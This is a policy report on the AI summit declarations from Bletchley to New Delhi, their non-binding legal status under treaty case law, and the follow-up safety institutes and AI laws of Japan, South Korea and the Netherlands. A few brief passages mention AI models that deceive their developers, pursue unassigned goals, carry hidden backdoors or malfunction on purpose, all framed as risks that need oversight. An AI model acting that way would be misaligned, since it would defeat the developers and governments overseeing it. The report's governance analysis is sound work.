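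Singh and colleagues defend the summit's agenda by arguing that AI rules can entrench the advantage of the countries and companies that already lead. They see the charter and the Global AI Impact Commons as a way to make cooperation on using AI more regular. That hope is reasonable, but the clauses on access are as weak as the Paris clause on safety. Frontier risk got less attention, yet developing countries got no firm promise of computing power, data or money in return. The summit did produce announcements of more than $200 billion in investment, and Time wrote that it worked as much as a trade fair as a place for diplomacy.

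### From safety to security

The word "safety" does not appear in the New Delhi Declaration. The closest equivalent is the pillar on "Secure and Trusted AI", where the endorsers noted that deepening their understanding of "the potential security aspects remains important". They also recognised the importance of security in AI systems, "industry-led voluntary measures", technical solutions and policy frameworks that enable innovation. The Khaleej Times' *Global summit calls for 'secure, trustworthy and robust AI'* described the tone on AI's dangers as cautious.

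Security usually implies an attacker, such as a thief who copies a model or a criminal who uses one to break into a bank. But a model that deceives its developer, or keeps pursuing a goal that nobody gave it, may cause harm without any outside attacker. The Bletchley Declaration covered such cases in its wording on control, though only in mild terms. The New Delhi Declaration has no equivalent phrase, and only a very broad reading of "trustworthy" would cover them.

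The summit's working group on the subject was titled "Safe and Trusted AI" and proposed an AI Safety Commons, according to Singh and colleagues. The declaration instead refers to "Secure and Trusted AI" and a Trusted AI Commons. The wording changed before the leaders arrived. The Council of the European Union's *Declaration to be endorsed by the Commission on behalf of the Union* (2026), a draft that EU officials circulated for approval on 13 February, already contained the new terms.

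The new vocabulary suited the UK and the United States, which had not signed the Paris Statement. The UK renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute within days of the Paris summit, and the United States dropped "safety" from its own institute's name in June 2025. The UK's decision to sign the New Delhi Declaration is still a little surprising, because one of its complaints about the Paris Statement was that it was unclear on global governance, and the New Delhi Declaration is no clearer.

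The endorsers also left out the UN panel and the Global Dialogue, although the General Assembly had appointed the panel's members only days earlier. DFRLab's *From Delhi to Geneva, what's next for AI governance?* (2026) described the omission as striking and as a sign that parallel efforts were drifting apart. A simpler explanation is that the United States had just voted against the panel and might not have signed a text that praised it. Brookings' *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit* (2026) fits this explanation, suggesting that the United States may accept voluntary cooperation while opposing formal global governance.

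If so, the organisers got the United States to sign partly by leaving out a body that Japan, South Korea and the Netherlands had helped to create through their promise in Paris.

Thirteen developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and the Indian company Sarvam AI, made separate commitments in New Delhi. They agreed to publish anonymised findings about how people use their systems and to strengthen testing in underrepresented languages and cultures. The language commitment responds to measurements by the network of safety institutes, which found weaker safeguards outside English. Unlike the commitments companies made in Seoul, these include no thresholds and no condition under which a company would withhold a model.

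Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who campaigns for AI safety, told the news agency AFP that the summit's commitments were "not completely inconsequential" and that the most important thing was that there were any at all, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Global summit calls for secure, trustworthy, robust AI* (2026). He wanted countries to turn them into binding law so that development could proceed "without imposing unacceptable risks". The declaration offers little basis for such laws, because a law has to specify a danger or a duty and the pillar on security specifies neither.

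### The next summit

Switzerland will host the fifth summit at the Palexpo centre in Geneva on 21 and 22 June 2027, about a month after the second UN dialogue in New York. Its theme is "Bridging Innovation and Trust". The Swiss Federal Office of Communications' *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026) lists the organisers' two priorities as using AI for prosperity and fostering its "trustworthy, responsible and safe use", so safety is back in the plan. Fabiola Gianotti, a former director-general of the physics laboratory CERN, is helping to shape the programme, and governments can contribute at preparatory events. The United Arab Emirates will host the following summit in 2028, according to Swissinfo (2026).

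## Whether any of the texts is legally binding

None of the summit texts is a treaty, so a government that ignores one does not break international law. Whether a text is binding depends on what the governments wrote and the circumstances in which they wrote it. The title alone does not settle the question, because governments have also concluded binding agreements under names such as "declaration", "minutes" and "memorandum of understanding".

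A state that breaches a treaty has to stop the breach and repair the damage. It may also have to defend itself in court if it has accepted that court's jurisdiction. Japan and the Netherlands have accepted the general jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice, with some exceptions, but South Korea has not. A state that ignores a political text risks criticism and the loss of its partners' goodwill, but not a legal claim.

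### How courts recognise a treaty

The 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties defines a treaty as a written agreement between states that is "governed by international law", "whatever its particular designation". A text's title therefore does not settle whether it is a treaty. The definition does not explain how to tell whether international law governs an agreement, but courts usually ask whether the governments intended to bind themselves legally.

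One of the leading cases arose from a dispute between Greece and Turkey over rights to the seabed of the Aegean Sea. In May 1975 their prime ministers met in Brussels and gave the press a joint communiqué, which neither had signed. In it, they said they had "decided" that the Court in The Hague should resolve the dispute. When Greece later brought the case alone, Turkey objected that a communiqué is not an agreement and that Turkey, at least, would have had to ratify it.

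In the *Aegean Sea Continental Shelf Case* (1978), the International Court of Justice knew of no rule that prevents a joint communiqué from being a binding agreement. To decide whether the Brussels communiqué was binding, the Court had to look "above all to its actual terms and to the particular circumstances" of its drafting. Greece stressed the word "decided". Turkey pointed to the next paragraph, where the prime ministers brought forward a meeting of experts, which suggested that they meant to keep negotiating. Four months before the communiqué, Greece had proposed that the two countries go to court jointly under a special agreement. The Court concluded that the prime ministers had made no unconditional commitment and found by 12 votes to 2 that it had no jurisdiction, according to its summary of the case.

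Greece lost even though the communiqué it relied on was worded more firmly than almost anything in the AI summit texts. The communiqué identified a dispute and the court that should decide it, whereas the countries at Bletchley resolved to cooperate and act "as appropriate".

In 1994, the International Court of Justice found that the minutes of a meeting were binding. The foreign ministers of Bahrain, Qatar and Saudi Arabia had signed them in Doha in December 1990. The minutes said that if Saudi mediation did not succeed by the following May, the dispute between Bahrain and Qatar over islands and sea borders could go to court under a formula that Bahrain had proposed. Bahrain later argued that the minutes were only a record of negotiations. According to the summary in *Case concerning Maritime Delimitation and Territorial Questions between Qatar and Bahrain* (1994), the judges disagreed because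 the minutes "enumerate the commitments to which the Parties have consented" and so created rights and obligations.

The judges found it unnecessary to consider what the ministers had privately intended. So a government that signs clear commitments cannot easily escape them by saying later that it did not intend to be legally bound.

The International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, is preparing guidance on how to distinguish treaties from non-binding agreements. Its special rapporteur, the French lawyer Mathias Forteau, reviewed the case law in a report for the International Law Commission (2025). He found that courts now look broadly at all the evidence of what the parties intended, without presuming that an agreement is binding or that it is not.

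*The 77th Session of the ILC through the Eyes of Research Assistants* (Santalova, 2026) reproduces five draft conclusions that the Commission provisionally adopted in 2026. Under these conclusions, whether an agreement is binding "depends on the intention of the participants". If they had no shared intention to bind themselves, it is not binding. An express statement in the agreement that it is not binding is "normally sufficient" to settle the question. Without such a statement, the reader has to weigh all the relevant elements together, case by case.

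The Bletchley, Seoul and Paris texts contain no statement that they are non-binding, but this omission does not make them treaties. *Non-Legally Binding International Agreements* (Fife, 2026), a statement by the chair of the Commission's drafting committee, reports that some members warned against inferring that an agreement is binding because it has no clause to the contrary.

### The summit texts under the test

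The Commission has not yet adopted its list of relevant elements, but Forteau's report collects those that courts have used.

| Element | A case where it counted | Bletchley, Seoul and Paris texts |
|---|---|---|
| Specific commitments | Minutes signed by Bahrain and Qatar (binding) | Mostly recognitions and broad intentions |
| Clause on entry into force | Memorandum between Kenya and Somalia (binding) | None |
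| Stated authority to sign for the government | The same memorandum | None |
| Approval under national constitutions | Minutes agreed by Bangladesh and Myanmar, which neither submitted for approval (not binding) | No provision for ratification |
| Registration with the UN | Memorandum between Kenya and Somalia, which Kenya had registered | No provision for registration |

The summit texts have no withdrawal clause and no procedure for resolving disputes. The governments used verbs such as "resolve", "plan" and "recognise" instead of "shall", which usually marks an obligation in a treaty.

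The UN Charter requires members to register their treaties, but registration is weak evidence of a text's status. The UN Secretariat's position is that registering a text does not turn it into a treaty. In the case between Qatar and Bahrain, Qatar waited six months to apply for registration, and the judges drew no conclusion from the delay. Registration could therefore support a conclusion based on a summit text's wording, but could not replace an analysis of that wording.

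The declaration on conduct in the South China Sea, which China and the countries of Southeast Asia signed in 2002, is a closer comparison than any of the cases in the table. It had a preamble, called its signatories "Parties" and used the word "undertake" for their promise to resolve disputes peacefully. When the Philippines brought a case against China, the arbitral tribunal still found that the declaration was not a binding agreement on settling disputes. Much of it "reaffirmed" existing duties, and other parts only described what the parties "may explore or undertake". The drafting history also indicated that the declaration was political. The Seoul Statement of Intent similarly lists steps that "may include" joint testing and shared datasets, but it lacks the 2002 declaration's firmer promises.

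The Paris promise to create a UN scientific panel and a global dialogue is probably the best candidate for a binding clause, but it repeats a commitment from the Global Digital Compact, which UN members adopted as part of a non-binding General Assembly resolution. Repeating a political promise does not make it legally binding. In the South China Sea case, China argued that several joint statements reinforced one another and so became binding, and the tribunal rejected the argument. Japan, South Korea and the Netherlands can therefore restate the same aims at every summit without gradually creating a treaty.

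The safety-testing statement from Bletchley is even less like a treaty, because it is a chair's statement and may not be an agreement between governments. The New Delhi Declaration uses weaker verbs and is no more likely to be a treaty than the earlier declarations. Governments have also used a non-binding text, the Pax Silica Declaration, for chip supply chains.

Governments have written binding rules on AI in a separate treaty, the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, which opened for signature in September 2024. The convention words its duties with "shall", requires ratification, sets a minimum number of ratifications before it enters into force and has a clause on disputes. Japan signed it on 11 February 2025, the same day it joined other governments in adopting the Paris Statement, a political text that did not need ratification.

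### How the EU classified the texts

The best documentary evidence of what any participant intended comes from the Council of the European Union, where the member states' governments meet. The European Commission needs the Council's approval before it signs a political text for the EU. The EU's Court of Justice confirmed this in 2016, in a case about a non-binding agreement with Switzerland, and officials of the EU institutions agreed on a procedure for such texts in 2017.

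The Council of the European Union's *End of written procedure* (2023) has the heading "Approval of non-binding instruments" and records that "all delegations voted in favour" of endorsing the Bletchley summit's communiqué on the EU's behalf. The three-day vote closed on 30 October 2023, two days before the summit opened.

The Commission classified all three joint Seoul texts the same way. The Council of the European Union's *Information to the Council and request for endorsement to sign* (2024) lists them as the leaders' declaration, the ministers' statement and the Statement of Intent. National delegations had discussed the drafts on 8 May, and officials revised them in response. The paper is a request for the Council to approve the texts on 21 May, so it is good evidence of how the Commission presented them, but it does not record a vote.

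A second unanimous vote, which closed on 6 February, preceded the Paris summit. The Council of the European Union's *End of written procedure* (2025) describes the summit statement as an "NBI", the EU's abbreviation for a non-binding instrument. Italy added a statement reserving its decision on whether to join the Public Interest AI Platform, but did not question the classification. According to the Council, delegations had discussed drafts of the Paris text at three meetings in January, so the Dutch government had several chances to object to the wording.

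These papers are valuable because officials wrote them before the summits, when there was no dispute to influence what they said. They are direct evidence only of what the EU and its members intended, since Japan and South Korea took no part in the votes. But a treaty requires a shared intention. In its submission to the International Law Commission, Switzerland suggested that if at least one participant did not want a treaty, the shared intention may amount only to a non-binding text. If that is right, the position of the EU and its members counts against a treaty between them and any other participant. Japan and South Korea could in theory have intended to bind themselves to each other through the same text, but nothing in its wording suggests they did.

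### The Netherlands in its own name and through the EU

The Netherlands agreed to four of the summit texts in its own name, and the EU agreed to them separately. A few days before Dutch representatives agreed to the Bletchley and Paris texts, the Dutch delegation in Brussels voted to approve each of them as non-binding. It would therefore be very difficult to argue that the Dutch government meant either text to be a treaty.

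Whether the leaders' texts are binding matters more, because they name the EU but not the Netherlands. Under the EU's founding treaties, an international agreement that the EU concludes also binds its member states, while a non-binding text does not. If the Seoul Declaration had been a binding agreement, the Netherlands would have had to comply with the parts within the EU's powers, even though no Dutch leader attended the session.

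EU members also have a duty of sincere cooperation, which can prevent a government from working against a common EU position in an international body. For example, Dutch officials might have trouble opposing cooperation between safety institutes after the EU had formally decided to promote it. Japan could not rely on that limit, because it would come from EU law.

### What the three parliaments would have to approve

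A treaty with real duties on frontier AI would normally need parliamentary approval in Tokyo, Seoul and The Hague.

Under Japan's constitution, the Cabinet concludes treaties but must get approval from the Diet, Japan's parliament, beforehand or, depending on the circumstances, afterwards. Since 1974 the government has sought approval only for treaties that affect legislation, create new financial obligations or are politically important enough to require ratification. A promise to exchange research staff might not need approval, but a duty to license frontier models would almost certainly require legislation and therefore the Diet's approval. If the two houses disagree and cannot reach a compromise, the lower house's decision prevails.

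In South Korea, the president concludes and ratifies treaties. The constitution lists the types that need the National Assembly's consent, including treaties that restrict sovereignty, impose important financial obligations or concern legislative matters. Treaties that the government has properly concluded and published have the same force as domestic law.

The Dutch constitution has the broadest requirement. The Netherlands may not become bound by a treaty without the prior approval of the States General, its parliament, except in cases set out by law. Parliament approves a treaty tacitly if neither house, nor a fifth of the members of either, asks for a vote within 30 days after the government sends it to both houses. Whether a text is binding also matters more than in many countries, because Dutch courts must set aside a statute that conflicts with a treaty provision binding on everyone.

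The governments adopted the texts at the summits, and none of the texts makes a government's participation conditional on later approval by its parliament or any other domestic body. This is consistent with the texts being political rather than legally binding, but does not prove it. In the case between Bangladesh and Myanmar, the judges treated the lack of constitutional approval only as "an additional indication" that the text was not binding. In the case between Qatar and Bahrain, the minutes were binding even though Qatar may not have followed its own constitutional rules.

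This distinction has already mattered for Japan and South Korea. In December 2015 their foreign ministers announced an agreement on women whom the Japanese military had forced into sexual slavery during the Second World War. Survivors challenged it before South Korea's Constitutional Court, which dismissed the case in 2019. The court considered it a political agreement that had not gone through the procedures for a treaty and created no clear legal rights or duties. Unlike the 2015 agreement, the Seoul and Paris texts are written joint documents, but their clauses are no more specific.

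According to the International Law Commission, the Dutch government gives its officials a brochure on memoranda of understanding that compares the terms suitable for binding and non-binding agreements. South Korea has indicated that it considers language, context and procedures, among other things, when deciding whether a text is binding. The choice of weak verbs at the summits was therefore probably deliberate.

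### Whether non-binding promises can have legal effects

A promise can bind a state even without a treaty. In 1973, Australia and New Zealand sued France over its atmospheric nuclear tests in the South Pacific. The next year, the French president and ministers publicly announced that the current series of atmospheric tests would be the last. In the *Nuclear Tests* cases, the International Court of Justice held that these announcements bound France, although nobody had formally accepted them or given France anything in return.

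This reasoning is hard to apply to the AI summits, even though senior representatives made public promises there too, because France promised to stop one clearly defined activity and anyone could tell whether it did. Under the International Law Commission's 2006 principles, a unilateral declaration creates obligations only if it is "clear and specific", and any doubtful obligation must be read narrowly. The Bletchley resolve to "intensify and sustain our cooperation" would not meet that standard.

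A later case weakens the argument further. In 1975 the president of Mali told a journalist that his country would accept a mediation commission's decision on its border with what is now Burkina Faso, even if the commission drew the line through Mali's capital. In 1986 the judges held that this remark did not bind Mali, because the two countries could have made a formal agreement if they wanted a binding result. The governments at Bletchley, Seoul and Paris could also have made one.

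The principle of good faith governs how states carry out their existing obligations, but does not create new ones. A related doctrine, estoppel, can stop a state from going back on a clear position after another state has relied on it and suffered as a result. If Japan closed its own testing programme because the Netherlands had "planned" to share evaluation datasets, and no datasets arrived, Japan would struggle to show that it was reasonable to rely on a plan to share them only "as appropriate". Santalova, who assisted the Russian member of the International Law Commission, reports that members were cautious about applying good faith or estoppel to non-binding agreements.

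A non-binding text can still help lawyers interpret an existing treaty, contribute to customary law or become a step towards a new treaty. The Seoul ministers' statement may help with interpretation, because its paragraph on chemical and biological weapons refers to the conventions on each. All three countries are parties to both conventions, which require them to prohibit people on their territory from developing such weapons. A lawyer could cite the statement as a sign that governments consider AI help in developing these weapons relevant to those duties.

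The statement would not settle the interpretation, because its signatories are only a small share of the parties to either convention. More importantly, the duty comes from the conventions. If the Dutch government knowingly let someone in the Netherlands use an AI model to develop a biological weapon, it would breach the Biological and Toxin Weapons Convention even if its ministers had agreed to nothing in Seoul.

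Political texts can also have considerable influence without legal force. The Helsinki Final Act of 1975, which the United States, the Soviet Union and 33 other states signed, included a clause making it ineligible for registration as a treaty. Dissidents in the Soviet bloc nevertheless used its human rights provisions to challenge their governments, and the signatories reviewed its implementation at follow-up meetings. The AI summits have follow-up meetings too, but governments do not have to use them to report on how they carried out the earlier texts. A Dutch member of parliament can ask a minister what the government has done since Bletchley, but many different answers would be consistent with the declaration.

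## What Japan, South Korea and the Netherlands did afterwards

Since the Bletchley summit, Japan and South Korea have opened AI safety institutes and passed AI laws, and the EU's AI Act has begun to apply in the Netherlands. Most of these measures match intentions the governments had stated, such as building expertise or making risk-based policies. But governments had started work on several of them before November 2023, so the match alone does not show that the summits caused them.

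### Japan's AI Safety Institute

Japan opened its AI Safety Institute in February 2024, three months after the Bletchley summit. No summit text required this, and the Seoul Declaration, which supports safety institutes, came later, in May 2024.

Japanese officials have given two accounts of why they founded the Japan AI Safety Institute. In *AISI機能強化の方向性（案）* (2026), a draft plan for strengthening the institute, Japan's Cabinet Office wrote that the Bletchley summit prompted the creation of the British and American institutes, and that Japan then set up its own after an instruction from Prime Minister Fumio Kishida in December 2023. However, recent slides from the Japan AI Safety Institute (2026) present its founding as a result of the Hiroshima AI Process and leave Bletchley out of the timeline. The institute's timeline from a year earlier included the summit (Japan AI Safety Institute, 2025).

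The Cabinet Office's account explains the timing better. Japan had started the Hiroshima process in May 2023 without founding an institute, and Kishida gave the instruction only weeks after the UK had launched one at Bletchley. The Hiroshima process probably explains why Japan was interested in the subject at all. If the Cabinet Office's account is right, the British example influenced Japan more than the declaration's text did.

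The institute has been small from the start. According to its *National Status Report on AI Safety in Japan 2025* (2026), it had about 30 full-time and part-time staff in March 2026, compared with about 200 in the British institute and about 60 each in the American institute and the EU AI Office. Some of the 30 also work for other bodies. The Cabinet Office lists 380 million yen for the Japanese institute in the supplementary budget for the 2024 financial year. It puts the British institute's initial budget at £100 million, or about 20 billion yen, more than 50 times as much.

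The institute has mostly written guidance for companies on how to evaluate AI systems, attack them to find weaknesses (red teaming), manage data quality and respond to incidents. In September 2025 it released a free evaluation tool with its source code, and about ten companies joined a group to improve the tool. It has also helped revise Japan's AI guidelines for business and write international standards.

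The Cabinet Office found that the institute could not yet build evaluation tools or evaluate models itself, and blamed a shortage of staff and money. It noted that companies such as NEC had built the evaluation tool under contract. The National Institute of Informatics, a separate research body, had made the Japanese test data that the institute shared with other countries. The institute had also not analysed hidden backdoors in AI models or whether a model might deliberately malfunction.

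In the joint tests of 2025, Japan co-led the language tests and ran its own in Japanese, but relied on its research institutes for much of the expertise. The Seoul Declaration allows for this, but relying on institutes is less useful in an emergency, when the government may need one team that can test a model within days.

### Japan's plans to expand the institute

In December 2025 Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi told ministers to strengthen the institute, aiming for 200 staff like its British counterpart. Japan's first AI Basic Plan, which the cabinet adopted four days later, called for roughly doubling the staff immediately. The Cabinet Office's roadmap has 60 staff in the 2026 financial year and 100 by the 2028 financial year, a slower pace than Takaichi's instruction suggests. Ministries were arranging to lend the institute 13 people.

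The institute's funding has grown faster than its staff. The supplementary budget for the 2025 financial year included 8.8 billion yen to strengthen the institute, about 23 times the 380 million yen of the year before. The planned work includes tools for checking Japanese output and research on the safety of robots that work alongside people, so not all of the money is for testing frontier models.

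Hiring may be the harder problem. The institute reported that civil service pay rules make it difficult to compete for AI specialists. The governing party had proposed letting it pay more than the civil service does. The institute also works with 12 ministries and agencies and five research bodies, which have different rules for handling information, and it described this structure as slow.

If the expansion goes to plan, the institute will test whether people could misuse frontier models, including to make chemical and biological weapons, a danger the ministers in Seoul had also named. The institute would start with new products from companies that have signed agreements with it. Anthropic signed one in October 2025, covering the exchange of information on evaluations and the development of tools, but the Cabinet Office's description of the agreement does not include a promise to hand over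 models before release.

Japan's cabinet adopted a second AI Basic Plan on 14 July 2026. The plan calls for "proactive evaluation of highly capable frontier AI" to prevent threats to national security, and for a mechanism to pass the results to the ministries that write rules (Cabinet Office, 2026). It sets no date for the first evaluation.

Jiji Press' *Japan Revises AI Policy Guidelines to Bolster Cybersecurity* (2026) connected the revised plan to rapid advances in AI, including the launch of Anthropic's Claude Mythos, and to the growing threat of cyberattacks. But Takaichi had already asked in December for a fuller plan by the summer, so Mythos may have affected the plan's content more than its timing. The summits seem to have had little to do with this second stage, except that Japan now wants to host one. Takaichi asked for this to happen as soon as possible, and the July plan repeats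 the aim.

### What Japanese law requires of developers

Japan's main AI law is the *Act on Promotion of Research and Development* (2025), usually called the AI Promotion Act. Parliament passed it on 28 May 2025, according to the Cabinet Office's *Outline of the Act on Promotion of Research and Development*, and it has applied in full since 1 September 2025.

The act is mainly about promoting AI. It has no category for frontier models, sets no compute threshold and does not require developers to test a model or tell the government about it. The most relevant duty, in Article 7, is that businesses that develop or provide AI products "must cooperate" with the government's measures. Article 13 requires the government to write guidelines that follow international norms. Under Article 16, the government studies cases in which AI has harmed people's rights and interests, and gives companies guidance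 and advice based on its findings.

The act contains no penalties. Chambers' legal guide *AI Regulation in Japan* adds that the government may publish the name of a company that violates its obligations. If an American developer released a model in Japan that gave people real help with making a pathogen, the government could use the act to investigate, advise the company to add safeguards and name it publicly if it did nothing. It could not use the act to fine the company or order it to withdraw the model.

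Publicity may still work well on a company that wants Japanese customers, especially government ones, but it would have less effect on a developer that only publishes a model for anyone to download.

Article 12 of the act also requires the government to promote the expansion and shared use of large-scale computing facilities. The second Basic Plan goes further and includes the aim of expanding domestic production and supply of computing resources and semiconductors, according to Japan's Cabinet Office's *Summary of the Japan's Second AI Basic Plan* (2026).

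The evidence links the act more closely to the Hiroshima process, which Japan launched six months before Bletchley, than to the summits. In its timeline of AI governance, the Cabinet Office describes the act as providing for guidelines in line with that process. The government adopted the guidelines in December 2025. Leaders at the Seoul summit had also supported putting the Hiroshima code of conduct into practice, so Japan's continued work on its own project was consistent with the Seoul Declaration.

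Stricter rules remain possible. In the July plan, the government promises to review the act "proactively and continuously" because of the risks from highly capable frontier AI. This gives a clearer purpose for review than the act's general review clause, but the plan proposes no specific duties for developers.

### South Korea's institute and the AI Basic Act

President Yoon announced at the Seoul summit on 21 May 2024 that South Korea planned to set up an AI safety institute and join the international network, according to Asia Business Daily's *President Yoon*. The institute opened on 27 November 2024, six days after the network launched, within the Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute, a government-funded laboratory.

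South Korea's AI safety institute has the strongest link to a summit of any measure in the three countries. Yoon announced it while co-chairing the leaders' session, the same day the leaders adopted a declaration supporting such institutes. South Korea might well have founded one anyway, since the UK, the United States and Japan already had theirs, but hosting the summit gave Yoon a reason to announce it then.

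Japan's Cabinet Office groups the Korean institute with those of Singapore and Canada, which rely heavily on open-source tools and the wider research community. The British and American institutes build more of their capability in-house. Relying on outside work makes sense for South Korea, which has strong universities and less access to the leading developers.

South Korea's National Assembly passed the AI Basic Act in December 2024, and it took effect on 22 January 2026. Article 12 gives the country's AI safety institute a legal basis by letting the science minister operate it. Japan's AI Promotion Act does not mention the Japanese institute.

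Article 32, the key provision for frontier developers, applies to AI systems trained with more compute than a threshold set by presidential decree. The developer must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life, set up a way to monitor and respond to safety incidents, and submit the results to the science ministry. Large foreign companies with no office in South Korea must appoint a local representative for this purpose. This matters because most frontier developers are foreign.

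The decree sets the compute threshold at 10^26 FLOP. The science ministry can narrow the group further with criteria on how advanced a system is and how serious its risks are, so a developer that crosses the threshold does not automatically have the extra duties.

Enforcement is light. If a developer neglects its duties under Article 32, the ministry can order it to correct the problem, and a company that ignores the order faces a fine of up to 30 million won (roughly $20,000). The duties have applied since the act took effect, but the government announced a grace period of at least a year for fines, so no company will have to pay one before late January 2027.

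South Korean lawmakers began work on the act before the summits. A parliamentary subcommittee approved an earlier version of the bill in February 2023, nine months before Bletchley, but it lapsed when the Assembly's term ended in May 2024. The EU's AI Act was probably another influence. The Dutch government lists the Korean act among foreign laws drafted with the EU act as a reference, though it has an interest in showing that European rules set an example.

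South Korea's compute threshold of 10^26 FLOP did not come from a summit text either, since none of those texts contains one. The United States had used the same figure in an executive order of 30 October 2023, two days before the Bletchley summit opened. President Donald Trump revoked that order in January 2025, but the figure remains in Korean law.

The summits may still have helped the act pass. The new Assembly approved it seven months after the Seoul summit and included a clause on the institute that Yoon had announced there. This suggests that the Seoul summit added an institution and some urgency to a law that was already in progress.

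### The EU's duties for general-purpose models

In the Netherlands, the rules for frontier developers come from the EU's AI Act. Aerdts (2026), the state secretary for economic affairs and climate, summarised them in answers to parliament. Developers of all general-purpose models must prepare technical documentation covering the model's purpose, training methods and data, among other things. Developers of models with "systemic risk" must also map those risks and look for vulnerabilities.

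The act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of the model meeting that condition, or of learning that it will. The developer can argue that its model is an exception, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk. The developer must evaluate the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft.

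These duties have applied to new models since 2 August 2025. Developers have until August 2027 to make older models comply. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €50 billion, the maximum would be €1.5 billion.

The EU AI Office supervises the models on behalf of the Commission. An American company that offers a model in the Netherlands answers to the AI Office for these duties, and the Dutch government cannot set its own threshold. The Netherlands has some influence through the European AI Board, where member states help clarify how the act applies.

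| | Japan | South Korea | Netherlands, under EU law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main law | AI Promotion Act | AI Basic Act | AI Act |
| Compute threshold | None | 10^26 FLOP, with further criteria | 10^25 FLOP, as a presumption |
| Main duties for frontier developers | Cooperate with government measures | Assess and reduce risks; monitor incidents; submit results | Evaluate the model; reduce risks; report serious incidents; secure the model |
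| Supervisor | National government | Science ministry | EU AI Office |
| Maximum fine for these duties | None | 30 million won for ignoring an order, after the grace period | 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, more than two years before Bletchley, so the summit did not cause it. Negotiators agreed on the rules for general-purpose models in December 2023, five weeks after the summit, but they had been arguing about them for most of that year. Their final deal fits the Bletchley agenda of "respective risk-based policies".

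The summits are more likely to have influenced the EU's code of practice for these models. Under the code, published in July 2025, developers of the most capable models are expected to write a safety framework, as companies had promised to do in Seoul about 14 months earlier. The Dutch government (2025) told parliament that OpenAI, Google and Mistral had signed the code. The resemblance doesn't prove that the summits influenced the code, since the act already required developers to manage systemic risk. But the Seoul commitments had given several of the same companies a head start on writing such frameworks.

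### How many chips it takes to reach a threshold

The Korean and European thresholds are easier to grasp in terms of chips and time. Nvidia's H100 has a rated speed of about 10^15 operations a second in the 16-bit arithmetic often used for training. Chips spend some of their time waiting for data and for one another, so this example assumes that training uses 40% of the rated speed on average. Each chip then performs about 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, or about 3.5 × 10^19 a day.

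Dividing 10^25 by that daily total gives about 290,000 chip-days, where one chip-day is one accelerator running for one day. Reaching 10^26 takes about 2.9 million chip-days.

| Accelerators | Time to reach 10^25 FLOP | Time to reach 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 289 days | About 8 years |
| 10,000 | 29 days | 289 days |
| 100,000 | 3 days | 29 days |

Chips twice as fast would halve these times. A developer that kept its chips busier would also finish sooner, but the law would treat its model the same way because the threshold is based on the number of operations.

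A developer that trains a model on 10,000 of these accelerators for 100 days uses about 3.5 × 10^25 FLOP. If it offered the model in the Netherlands, it would have to notify the European Commission and take on the duties for systemic risk. The Korean duties would not apply, because the total is well below 10^26 FLOP. Japan has no such threshold.

If renting one accelerator costs $2 an hour, 2.9 million chip-days cost about $140 million. The maximum Korean fine of about $20,000 is negligible by comparison, so a company that obeyed an order from the ministry would probably do so for other reasons, such as its reputation or access to the Korean market.

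Neither threshold limits how many chips anyone makes. Suppose a manufacturer sells 100,000 of the accelerators in this example. If one developer buys them all and trains a single model for 29 days, the model reaches 10^26 FLOP. The developer then has systemic-risk duties in the EU and may have further duties in South Korea. If ten developers buy 10,000 each and train separate models for 28 days, each model reaches about 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP, just below the European threshold.

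The manufacturer has sold the same number of chips in both cases and has no duty under either threshold. The suppliers of its lithography machines, photoresist and high-bandwidth memory have none either. The manufacturer could double its output the next year without affecting anyone's obligations, unless a developer used the extra chips for a larger training run. A data centre that only runs finished models adds nothing to the count, even if it runs 100,000 accelerators all year.

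A cap on chip production would limit how many training runs of 10^26 FLOP the world could carry out, but it would not oblige developers to test their models. If governments limited the manufacturer to 100,000 accelerators a year, one developer could still buy them all and reach 10^26 FLOP in a month. Governments would still need a law such as the European or Korean one to require testing.

Training compute is also an imperfect guide to danger. Developers keep finding ways to get more capability from the same number of operations, so a model below the threshold may be as capable as an older one above it. Aerdts told parliament that a model's capabilities also depend heavily on the "harness", the software and other technical infrastructure around it. A company can improve that software after training without using any more training compute. The thresholds are best understood as a way to decide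 which models deserve closer attention. The ministers in Seoul had planned to work out when a model's risks become severe, and the thresholds do not settle that.

### The Dutch International AI Strategy

The Dutch government sent its International AI Strategy to parliament on 3 July 2026. Its three goals are competitiveness, sovereignty over AI (including access to the most advanced models), and responsible and safe use. Several of the strategy's plans would bring the Netherlands closer to what Japan and South Korea already do.

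The Dutch government intends to seek a connection with the international network of safety institutes. It is also studying whether a Dutch AI safety institute would be desirable and feasible, given the bodies that already advise it on AI. An institute with staff and a budget is still a long way off, though the prime minister's support for the idea in September makes one more likely. Japan's institute had by then been open for two and a half years.

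The Netherlands has no institute, but this does not break any promise it made at the summits. It can cite its existing advisers and the EU AI Office in support of the Bletchley aim of building expertise within government, though neither gives it a national team dedicated to testing frontier models.

The strategy contains no budget. Ministries carry out their own parts of it. The government will report to parliament every two years, so the first regular report is due around the middle of 2028. Members of parliament can ask for an update sooner.

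The Dutch government had promised the strategy in response to a parliamentary motion of 14 May 2024, a week before the Seoul summit. In its letter of December 2025, the government mentioned that Dutch ministers or state secretaries had attended the summits at Bletchley Park and in Paris, but only in a passage on cooperation with the global South. The strategy lists earlier policies that it is meant to build on, including the EU AI Act, the Council of Europe convention and the UN's Global Digital Compact, but none of the summit declarations.

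The summits did have some influence on the Dutch strategy. It cites the International AI Safety Report for its account of the risks, and the network the government wants to approach developed from the Seoul Statement of Intent. Without the summits, the government might still have written a strategy, but it would have had no such network to join.

By the summer, dependence on American models was a more immediate concern. On 12 June 2026, three weeks before the strategy went to parliament, Anthropic switched off its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models after a US export control decision. Aerdts confirmed that all users had lost access and that the Dutch government had received no warning, and acknowledged that Europe had no model of comparable quality. None of the summit texts gives the Netherlands a right to notice of such a decision. The United States has since lifted the restrictions.

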